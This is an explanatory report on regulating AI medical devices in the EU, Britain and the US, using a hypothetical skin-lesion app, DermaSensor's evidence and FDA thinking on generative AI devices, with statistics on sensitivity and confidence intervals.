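In the EU, needing a notified body also affects how the AI Act of 2024 classifies a device. Under the Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, and an outside body must assess that product. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, most AI devices therefore become high-risk automatically, and only those whose makers may certify themselves, such as some Class I devices, are likely to avoid this classification.

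The Act places most of the resulting duties on the provider, which for a medical device is normally its manufacturer. Many have a counterpart in the MDR:

| AI Act duty | What the MDR already requires | What the AI Act adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | A risk management system for health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data governance | Sound clinical data, but no specific rules for training data | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data, including checks for bias |
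| Technical documentation | A full technical file | Details of the model and its development, in the same file |
| Logging | No general duty | Automatic records of events while the system runs |
| Transparency | Instructions for use | Information that helps users interpret the output, including known limits |
| Human oversight | Design for safe use | Means for a person to understand, override or stop the system |
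| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance and IT security | Declared accuracy measures and protection against attacks on the model or its data |
| Quality management and monitoring after sale | Both | AI-specific procedures, which can go into the existing systems |

For the lesion model, the requirements in the data row would probably change most. The MDR already requires the company to show that the app performs as claimed for the people it is meant for, so a notified body could object to a test set with very few images of dark skin. The AI Act also covers how the company gathered and labelled its training photographs and whether it checked them for bias. The requirements in the logging row would mean a little new engineering for a simple app.

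The Act also places duties on deployers. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that bought the model would have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and keep its logs, but someone using it to check their own moles at home would not.

A device's ordinary assessment under the MDR also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the manufacturer does not need a separate certification. The notified body may check both sets of requirements if it has the necessary competence. The added requirements still mean more documents and more for the notified body to find fault with, and manufacturers have tried hard to avoid them.

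### The dispute over double regulation

The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. For products in Section A, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For those in Section B, nearly all the duties apply only if the EU writes them into the product law. Medical devices were in Section A from the start, and their makers were due to comply from 2 August 2027.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would delay the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready but keep medical devices in Section A. On 16 December it proposed a revision of the MDR that would move them to Section B. Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would still have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it made detailed rules under the MDR, and that notified bodies assessing such devices would have to meet some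 of the Act's standards for competence. Until those rules existed, however, manufacturers would be free of most of the Act's duties.

The European Parliament took up the idea in its position on the Omnibus. Its committees approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9 (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*), and the full Parliament adopted its amendments later that month. Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A to Section B, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted devices to stay under both regimes.

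The Council's position on devices prevailed in the agreement negotiators reached on 7 May, which moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. If that is right, machines and medical devices are treated differently partly because of bargaining, as well as any difference in risk. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, and the high-risk duties will now apply to devices from 2 August 2028.

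Manufacturers got some concessions. Under the text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must adopt further rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where the AI Act's duties may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept this form.

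Another concession narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists the user or makes a product more efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This could help the maker of a scanner with an AI feature for scheduling appointments, but it would not help the programmer's company, because the lesion model is the device itself, not a component.

A manufacturer that has lawfully supplied at least one unit of a model before August 2028 may also keep supplying that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption may be less useful for AI software than it seems, since developers often improve a product by retraining it, which could count as a significant change. It also gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged when a better one is available.

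MedTech Europe had argued that the MDR already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that a second set of duties adds complexity and may slow patients' access to new technology without improving protection. The table shows that the two sets of duties overlap, but it is too strong to say that the second adds no protection, because the MDR has no specific rules on training data or logging. A stronger argument for the industry is that these requirements could be added to the MDR, where the same people would apply them in the same procedure.

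The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) asked legislators in March to keep devices in Section A, warning that the lack of a clear legal framework endangers the quality and safety of care and undermines trust in it. The German association TÜV-Verband has also warned that exemptions from the AI Act, together with fewer independent checks, could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, while MedTech Europe's members would save money without them. The practical weakness in the industry's plan is that moving devices to Section B would remove the duties on a fixed date, while their replacements would depend on rules that the Commission had yet to write.

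### The revision of the MDR

The May agreement did not settle the matter, because the December proposal to revise the MDR still includes the move to Section B and is still before the legislature. Gleiss Lutz concluded in May that the move would not happen, but several member states still supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. Its text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. As of June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, and the member states had not yet agreed theirs.

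Under the Commission's proposal, the revised MDR would generally apply six months after entering into force. It would therefore have to enter into force by about the start of February 2028 to spare manufacturers the AI Act duties that begin that August. A company planning a device today has to prepare for duties that may be reduced or removed shortly before they begin.

The proposed change to Rule 11 could matter just as much. Software for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring usually starts in Class IIa today, but under the proposal it would start in Class I and move up only in listed situations. Ordinary Class I software needs no notified body, so its makers would also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, even if devices stayed in Section A. How much software would benefit is uncertain. Gleiss Lutz warns that the wording is broad enough to put a program in Class IIa merely because doctors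 use it in "non-serious situations", which would leave hardly anything in Class I and make the present problem worse. The lesion model would be unlikely to drop to Class I on any reading, because skin cancer is serious.

Manufacturers of higher-class devices would also face lighter checks. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In-Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), describes certificates with no fixed expiry date, remote audits in place of site visits, and unannounced audits only for a specific reason. Surveillance audits could take place every two years if no safety issues had arisen. For Classes IIa and IIb, the notified body would examine the file of one representative device from a group, a category or even a company's entire portfolio. The smallest companies would pay at least 50 per cent less in fees, and small companies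 at least 25 per cent less. The Commission expects the package to save the industry more than €3 billion a year.

Member states broadly support the aims, but the Council of the European Union reports that several are wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications. Some also fear that the fee cuts could threaten the finances of notified bodies, especially small ones. If that left manufacturers with fewer bodies to apply to, it would work against one of the reform's aims, which is to speed up certification.

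### The British route

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that derive from the EU's older device directives, so it has the same four classes but no equivalent of Rule 11. More software therefore stays in Class I, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance and registers the product with the MHRA before supplying it. An approved body must certify devices in the higher classes, which then carry the UKCA mark. Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, and many companies rely on a European certificate instead of a British one. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The government plans to move much medical software into higher classes, and the MHRA has considered authorising some AI in stages. Until the classification rules change, the company selling the lesion app might be able to argue for Class I in Britain while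 needing a notified body to sell the same app in Ireland.

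## The evidence a reviewer asks for

A device's maker has to give FDA reviewers evidence that its AI model works, because they cannot tell this from the code. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an FDA draft guidance document for 510(k), De Novo and PMA applications, gives the fullest description of the evidence they want.

The agency had planned to publish the draft by September 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), but it came out the following January. In 2026 Michelle Tarver said that her staff were still reviewing comments and planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Without a final version, makers have only the nonbinding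 draft to work from.

### What the maker submits

In the file, the maker describes the device, including the software's inputs and outputs, who will use it and how much of the work it takes over from people. For the lesion app, the programmer's company would have to list the phones it works with, explain that customers photograph their own skin, and say whether anyone can change the threshold for "suspicious". The FDA also wants to see the screens and suggests sending a video.

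The maker needs to describe the model separately, in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent. People who train image models often start from one that somebody else has trained on other pictures. The FDA wants to know which data went into that earlier model and how the maker obtained the model, which could be awkward for someone who began as a hobbyist.

Much of the detail concerns data. The company would have to say which clinics both its training and its test photographs came from, when they were taken, how many there were in each set and what kinds of patients they showed. It would also have to explain its reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of what each lesion was. For a cancer, that evidence is a biopsy. But doctors seldom biopsy a mole that looks harmless, so the company would need another way to establish that its harmless examples were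 harmless. According to the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), FDA advisers who discussed this problem in 2022 generally favoured biopsy, but some thought that agreement among experts could be enough for certain benign lesions.

The FDA is particularly concerned about models that learn the wrong thing. In one of its examples, photographs of melanomas include a ruler. If doctors placed rulers only beside the lesions that worried them, a model can score well by detecting rulers. Testing it on more photographs from the same clinic will not reveal the problem, because those photographs follow the same pattern. The FDA therefore wants makers to keep the test data away from the developers and, in general, to collect that data at different sites from the training data. It suggests that three or more clinical sites in different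 parts of the United States may be appropriate. A company that relies on data from foreign patients has to explain how those patients compare with American ones.

The maker should then report performance separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, including camera brand. A good average can hide poor results in one group. The FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in each group, and does not expect enough for a statistically firm answer unless the maker makes a specific claim about that group. A maker can therefore meet the request and still leave much doubt about performance in groups where the disease is rare.

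Tests of the software alone are often not enough, because a doctor may ignore a correct alarm or trust a false one. For software that helps doctors interpret images, makers usually run a reader study, in which doctors judge the same cases with and without the software's answer. Consumers use a mole-checking app without a doctor, so the company would instead have to show that ordinary people can take a usable photograph and understand what "not suspicious" means. Someone who thinks it means the mole is harmless might ignore it if it later starts to bleed.

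The file also covers risks from misunderstanding and from attack. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts altered examples into the training data. This would be a concern for a programmer who had gathered photographs from a public website. In model evasion, the attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. The FDA asks for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the software, and for tests that feed it malformed data.

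Finally, the maker has to supply the label and, for most applications, a summary that the FDA will publish. The FDA wants the label to include the source of the training data, the device's performance and its known weaknesses, so that users can learn about them. For a consumer app, this information has to be in language that customers can understand. A plan for monitoring the device after release is generally optional under 510(k).

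### How many cancers a test needs

A reviewer needs sensitivity and specificity separately because overall accuracy can be misleading. In the earlier example of 1,000 home users, the lesion app caught 18 of 20 cancers, but only about 8 per cent of its alarms were right. It labelled 802 of the 1,000 lesions correctly, an accuracy of about 80 per cent. A program that called every lesion harmless would be 98 per cent accurate but would find no cancer.

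The reviewer also needs to know how many cancers are behind the figure. Eighteen out of 20 is 90 per cent, but so is 90 out of 100, and the larger test is much better evidence. Statisticians express the difference with a confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result. One common method, Wilson's, uses the observed share p, the number of cases n and, for a 95 per cent interval, the constant z = 1.96:

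Centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a model detects 18 out of 20 cancers, the interval for its detection rate is centred on 83.6 per cent with a margin of 13.7 points, so it runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. The model might miss one cancer in 33 or nearly one in three. If it detects 90 out of 100, the interval is about 83 to 94 per cent.

The app's specificity of 80 per cent is much more certain, with an interval of about 77 to 82 per cent, because it was tested on 980 harmless lesions. Cancers are scarcer, and at the same rate of disease the company would have to enrol about 5,000 people to find 100 of them. If only five of those cancers were in people with dark skin, the interval for sensitivity in that group would be 57 to 100 per cent even if the app detected all five.

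Developers often get around the shortage of cancer cases by assembling a test set with many more cancers than a doctor would normally see. This can give a more precise estimate of sensitivity at a reasonable cost. But the share of alarms that are correct in such a set doesn't indicate what share would be correct in ordinary use, and the cancers in the set may be more obvious than those people photograph at home.

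### What DermaSensor's maker showed

The FDA's decision summary for DermaSensor, the handheld device for family doctors, shows what evidence the agency has accepted for a product similar to the programmer's. The text is in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*.

The company's main study was unusually thorough for an AI device. Thirty primary care doctors at 18 sites in the United States and four in Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. The doctors scanned each lesion, but neither they nor the patients saw the result, so it could not influence anyone's care. The doctors then biopsied every lesion, and two to five specialists checked each diagnosis, so the company knew which lesions were harmless and which were cancers.

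The biopsies found 224 cancers or severely atypical moles. DermaSensor flagged 214 of them, a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for the doctors' own judgement. But it correctly classified only 281 of the 1,355 harmless lesions, a specificity of 20.7 per cent, compared with 54.2 per cent for the doctors.

Judging by these figures, an alarm from the device adds very little. Of all the lesions scanned, 14 per cent were cancerous or severely atypical, compared with 17 per cent of those the device flagged. A negative result was more informative, because only 3.4 per cent of those lesions were malignant, according to DermaSensor. But negative results were less repeatable. When doctors scanned 64 lesions repeatedly, positive results agreed between scans about 95 per cent of the time and negative ones only 46 per cent. The FDA described this repeatability as low, but accepted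 it in light of the clinical results and had the figures included in the labelling.

One of the study's two main targets was easy to meet, because it only required the device's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100 per cent. A device that flagged lesions at random would score 100. If it flagged 95 per cent of them, for example, it would catch 95 per cent of cancers and clear 5 per cent of harmless lesions. DermaSensor scored 116 and the unaided doctors 137. The comparison is a little unfair to the device, which was set to flag lesions much more readily than the doctors did. According to the summary, if the doctors had flagged enough lesions to match its sensitivity, their specificity would have fallen to 9.0 per cent. The device also met the other, more demanding target of catching more cancers than the doctors did.

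The FDA judged the low specificity acceptable because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary referral and because a doctor makes the final decision. Reader studies gave this reasoning some support. In one, 108 doctors looked at images of 50 lesions, half of them malignant. When they saw the device's result, their sensitivity rose from 82.0 to 91.4 per cent, while their specificity fell from 44.2 to 32.4 per cent. In another study, focused on pigmented lesions, doctors who saw the result corrected 248 decisions not to refer a cancer but wrongly withdrew 49 referrals. The doctors in both studies judged images, so the results cannot show whether patients were diagnosed earlier or lived longer.

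The overall sensitivity also combines diseases of very different severity. DermaSensor flagged 84 of 86 squamous cell carcinomas and 88 of 90 basal cell carcinomas, which are common and seldom fatal. It flagged 24 of 29 melanomas, or 83 per cent, with a confidence interval from 64 to 94 per cent. Sensitivity was higher, at 37 of 41, when the company counted severely atypical moles with melanomas and left out patients under 40, for whom the device is not authorised.

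The evidence was weakest for darker skin. Of the 1,005 participants, 976 were White and seven were Black. Dermatologists grade skin from type I, which always burns in the sun, to type VI, which never does. About 27 per cent of participants had types IV to VI, but they had only 12 of the 48 melanomas and severely atypical moles. The device caught ten of the 12 and the doctors caught eight. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the device's sensitivity, by Wilson's formula, runs from 55 to 95 per cent. In the training data, only 11 of 1,067 patients were known to have type V or VI skin, although the skin type of about a third was unknown.

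According to MassDevice, the company later reported a sensitivity of 96 per cent for skin types I to III and 92 per cent for types IV to VI, and concluded that melanin did not significantly affect the device. That conclusion rests on 48 skin cancers in the darker group, most of them not melanomas, so the evidence is weaker for melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to kill, than for the common skin cancers.

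The FDA noted the gap on the label and advised doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when they see a suspicious pigmented lesion on darker skin. It also required the company to test the device further after release in groups that earlier studies had under-represented, The Hospitalist reported. This resembles a compromise the agency's outside advisers had discussed. They unanimously wanted studies of skin-lesion devices to include all skin types, but would let a study proceed without some of them, according to an FDA record of the meeting. They also worried that companies might lose the motivation to collect the missing data once their products were on sale.

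The programmer's company could not build a comparable file from photographs on the internet. It would need to recruit patients and get biopsies, or a good substitute for them. The reclassification order in the Federal Register also records the advisers' view that software working alone should meet higher thresholds than software that assists a doctor, so DermaSensor's figures might not be good enough for a consumer app.

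### When the model meets other patients

Even a careful study's results may not hold for other patients. Researchers at UPMC, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, later ran an independent study of DermaSensor in 150 patients with concerning lesions. The device's sensitivity was 100 per cent, but its specificity was only 9.4 per cent, less than half the figure in the company's study, according to Dermatology Times (2025). The study was small, but a clinic that had planned for referrals based on the company's figures could have had considerably more than it expected.

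The best-known case of this kind is the sepsis model from Epic, which makes medical record systems. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

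Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning can move the threshold, but the choice of threshold cannot explain the lower area under the curve, which summarises performance at every threshold. The lower result is more likely due to differences in the patients, or in how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and decided when it began. A hospital that had read only Epic's figures could not have foreseen the problem, and hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then. The FDA's preference for test data from new sites would catch some such failures before release, although three sites cannot represent every hospital in the country.

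### How much evidence is enough

Few authorised AI devices have as much published evidence as DermaSensor. Eric Wu and colleagues, in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), read the public summaries of 130 devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which tested the software on existing records and images. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in different demographic groups.

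A larger review found some improvement, but from a low starting point. Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined the summaries of 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Just over half, 505, reported a clinical performance study, while 218 stated that none had been done. Among the 505, 8 per cent had a prospective study and 2 per cent had a randomised trial. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

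Both reviews measure what companies disclosed publicly, which may be less than what the FDA saw. A company's submission can include results for older women that the public summary omits. The reviews are therefore weaker evidence that the agency is careless, but a hospital choosing between products has only the summary. In its draft, the FDA says the public has consistently asked for more information about how the agency makes decisions, and it recommends that summaries describe the training and test data, including the patients represented.

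People who defend files with little evidence usually argue that evidence should be proportionate to risk. A program that outlines the heart on a scan may need only a test of its measurements, because the radiologist can see the outline and correct it. Requiring a randomised trial of every such product would cost a great deal and might keep useful ones from patients for years, without making anyone noticeably safer. The FDA follows this principle in the draft, where the appropriate evidence can range from laboratory tests to studies of patients' outcomes. The argument is much weaker for software that looks for a disease the doctor could overlook, because the software's errors may go unnoticed.

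In March 2026 the FDA moved two skin lesion devices for dermatologists, MelaFind and Nevisense, from Class III to Class II, so that similar products could in future use the 510(k) route. When its advisers considered the idea in July 2022, some thought there was enough information to write adequate special controls, but according to the Federal Register, most disagreed and wanted to know more about how the devices performed in real use.

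The agency replied that it could draw on the MelaFind application, published research and years of incident and recall reports. It also pointed out that the statute lets it write special controls from experience with a single device, and that these products only assist a dermatologist. This reply answers the legal objection well enough but the practical one less well, because incident reports are a poor record of missed cancers. If a device wrongly reassures a dermatologist, the patient may be diagnosed a year later without anyone connecting the delay to the device.

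The FDA tightened the controls in response, and these are binding, unlike the draft guidance. A maker must show that dermatologists judge lesions more accurately with the device than without it. The software alone must catch at least 90 per cent of the lesions most likely to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure. The tests must cover different ages, parts of the body and skin types, and must use the specific equipment that will supply the software's images. The maker must also collect data after release, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary. Such an exemption could leave out the data from real use that most of the advisers had found missing.

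DermaSensor belongs to a separate device type for doctors who are not skin specialists, so the 90 per cent rule does not apply to it. The result would have been close if the rule had applied, according to the figures in Innolitics. The device caught 87.5 per cent of melanomas and severely atypical moles in the whole study, and 90.2 per cent in patients aged 40 and over.

MelaFind went through premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, but was discontinued because its specificity of about 10 per cent led to unnecessary biopsies, according to Dermatology Times. Nevisense, approved the same way, is still on sale with a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 34 per cent. The stricter review did not stop MelaFind from reaching dermatologists despite its having little practical use, but it did produce the figures that let them see the problem.

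The March order is of little use to the programmer's company if it wants to sell to consumers. Several commenters on the proposal feared that consumers would use such devices on themselves, and the FDA agreed that untrained users would present different risks. The agency limited the new device type to prescription use by doctors trained in skin cancer, on lesions already found suspicious, and said it would need more data before considering general screening or triage.

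## Changes after authorisation and the problem of generative models

An authorisation covers the version of a device that its maker submitted. This works well enough for a hip implant, which may stay the same for years. But a company that sells a trained model keeps receiving new examples and can use them to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. Each retraining changes the numbers inside the model, so after a few updates the product on sale is no longer the one the FDA examined.

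American manufacturers can make small changes to a device without the FDA's permission, but they generally have to submit a new application before a significant one, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Retraining can count as significant even when the company only means to improve the model, because a model that gets better at finding melanomas on dark skin may get worse at something else. For a device cleared under 510(k), each such update could require another fee of about $26,000 and take several months. A company may therefore save up improvements for one large release or leave a known weakness unfixed, which leaves patients with the worse model in the meantime.

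### Agreeing on changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists changes that a company intends to make to its device after authorisation. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the company may make those changes without a new application. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into statute in 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The guidance applies to 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

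The company starts by describing each change it plans. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so "improve accuracy over time" would be too vague. Suitable changes include better performance on the same task and new kinds of input, such as photographs from another make of phone. The company also has to say whether every user will get the same update, and whether the software will update itself or a person will release each new version.

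For each change, the company then writes a protocol for how it will gather new data, keep the test cases separate from the training data, retrain the model, release the update and inform users. The protocol also sets the score the new version must reach. If a version misses that score, the company cannot release it under the plan.

The plan ends with an impact assessment, in which the company compares the changed device with the original, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how its tests will control the risks. It also has to consider the changes together, since two updates that are harmless separately could interfere with each other.

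Suppose the FDA has cleared the lesion model for use by family doctors, and the company plans to retrain it every year on new biopsied lesions from patients with dark skin. This retraining suits a plan well because the task and the users stay the same. The protocol might require higher sensitivity on dark skin, no loss of specificity, and enough evidence to rule out an overall sensitivity below 85 per cent. That last condition determines how much testing the company must do. Catching 90 of 100 cancers would not be enough, because the confidence interval extends down to about 83 per cent. If the new version catches 360 of 400, the interval is about 87 to 93 per cent, which meets the condition. At the rate of disease in DermaSensor's study, finding 400 cancers or severely atypical moles would take about 2,800 lesions. The impact assessment would have to cover the risk that the model gets worse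 on pale skin or leads to more needless biopsies.

The company would need a new application to sell the same model to consumers, even if it changed no code. Checking one's own moles at home is a different intended use, and changes made under a plan have to stay within the authorised use.

A competitor that uses the device as its 510(k) predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later update. This keeps unreviewed versions out of the chain of comparisons, but a new product may only have to match a model that the original manufacturer has since improved.

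Under a plan, the company judges its own test results, because the FDA does not see them before an update goes out. But the agency has at least approved the tests, which it could not have done under the exemption Harrison.ai wanted. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider set them out in advance as part of the original one.

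### What generative models break

The lesion model takes a photograph and returns one of two labels, so the company can test it by counting right and wrong answers. A generative model produces new text or images, and a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, can respond to almost anything a user types. If the company added a large language model to its app so customers could ask about their results, a customer might ask whether a mole that bled after shaving is dangerous, and then whether to stop taking a blood thinner.

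The company cannot test every question that people might ask. It may even struggle to say what the product is for, because the inputs and outputs are open-ended. Slides from the FDA list this difficulty among the scientific challenges of such devices. A language model may also give good advice in reply to one wording of a question and bad advice in reply to another, or different advice when someone repeats the same words, so one correct answer proves little.

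The company would probably rent access to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another firm has trained, and add its own instructions and limits on what the product will discuss. It may not know what data the other firm used to train the model, although the FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks for this information. The other firm can also update the model, which may change how the app behaves even if the company changes nothing.

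A change control plan is of limited help here. Hall Render notes that changes to generative products may be hard to specify in advance, and this company would have to describe a change that another firm had not yet decided to make. The company could negotiate for a fixed version and for notice of updates. It could also put the same questions to the model every night and compare the answers. The consultancy Innolitics reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that it suggested this method to the agency in 2024. Such a test would reveal a change only if it affected the answers to those questions.

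### UpDoc's insulin app

UpDoc obtained clearance for its insulin app by limiting what the language model does. The FDA cleared the app through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. The language model talks with the patient, but a fixed algorithm sets the dose, and a clinician supervises. The same readings always produce the same dose, so ordinary software testing works for the dosing algorithm, which is the part that could do the most direct harm.

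The patient still depends on the language model to some extent. If the model misread a blood sugar level given in the conversation, the algorithm would apply a sound rule to the wrong number.

In September 2026, nine months after UpDoc's clearance, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. This seems to contradict the clearance, but the spokesperson probably did not count UpDoc's app as generative AI-enabled. The FDA reviews what a device does, and the app is a device because it adjusts insulin, which the fixed algorithm does. On that reading, the FDA has not yet authorised a product in which a generative model makes the medical judgement. But it has cleared one that contains a language model, so it is wrong to say that no authorised device uses the technology.

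### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA says it does not set out what evidence future applications should contain. According to the law firm Covington, many companies had expected draft guidance. The firm notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later, so a formal policy on generative models could also be years away.

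The FDA is considering a grid for judging the risk of each function. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information without urging any action, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer.

The lesion app's chat could fall almost anywhere on the first axis. It could explain what melanomas usually look like, tell a customer to see a dermatologist this week, draft a referral for a doctor to approve, or book a biopsy itself. But independence alone does not determine the risk. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin or whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed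 strep throat would rank below software that independently ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

The FDA would look past the maker's wording and still treat an instruction as an instruction if it came with "talk to your doctor". Reviewers would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, since one that begins with general facts can end with advice. They could rate the same answer as riskier for a patient, who may have no means of checking it, than for a specialist. Needless alarms also count as harm, so a chatbot that sent every customer to a dermatologist would do badly even though it would never miss a cancer.

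Covington notes that the FDA does not say which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. These are probably the most important questions for a company deciding whether to invest in a product.

### Examining a model like a doctor

The FDA is considering assessing generative devices that answer open-ended questions in much the same way as doctors are assessed. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases, rather than on every patient the doctor might meet, and the doctor then practises under supervision. For a generative device, the process would begin with benchmarking, which means running the product through standard tests outside the clinic. The company would test the finished product, with its instructions and guardrails, because a good result for the foundation model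 alone is weak evidence of how the app that customers use will perform.

The paper lists ten elements to test, in four groups. The last column applies them to the lesion app's chat.

| Group | What the tests cover | Possible test for the lesion app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising urgent cases, staying within its purpose, admitting uncertainty | A customer describes a fast-growing mole but insists that it is nothing |
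| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | The chat has to ask whether the mole has changed before it gives advice |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers, and equal performance for different groups | Customers ask the same question in different dialects and with spelling mistakes |
| Agents only | Planning, noticing errors in other software, seeking human approval | A clinic's booking system fails halfway through a request |

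The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The people grading the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer. A second language model that met the same requirement could do the grading instead, making large tests much cheaper. Public tests are less reliable because their questions and answers may have been in the foundation model's training data. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA therefore asks whether outside organisations could hold secret sets of test cases.

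Even a good benchmark result may not carry over to real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. The least demanding method is to run the product on records from real patients. A company could also install it in a clinic but hide its answers from the staff (shadow deployment). Trained actors could play patients, or clinicians could judge the product's answers in real cases. The most demanding method is a prospective study, perhaps a randomised trial, but the FDA does not expect one for every device.

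A reviewer also needs something to compare the answers with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would get without the device, which might be none. The choice could decide whether a product passes, because a chatbot that only matched the median clinician would be worse than many patients' own doctors but could be a clear improvement for someone with no doctor.

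Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She adds that the FDA should first have asked how a maker should specify what a generative device is supposed to do. Without a specification, the company has no basis for setting its pass marks. This is a strong objection to the order of the FDA's questions, though the agency could still address it in later guidance.

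### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The most contentious idea in the paper is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitored it more closely after release. The agency suggests repeating the benchmarks at set times and after certain changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for performance drift. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate those systems. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links the idea to the difficulty of fully evaluating open-ended, adaptive products before they go on sale.

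Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues after the model and its users change, and can find failures nobody predicted. The consultancy has an interest in the outcome, because it sells help with such applications and has been urging the FDA to adopt this policy since 2024. Its argument about changing products is sound nonetheless.

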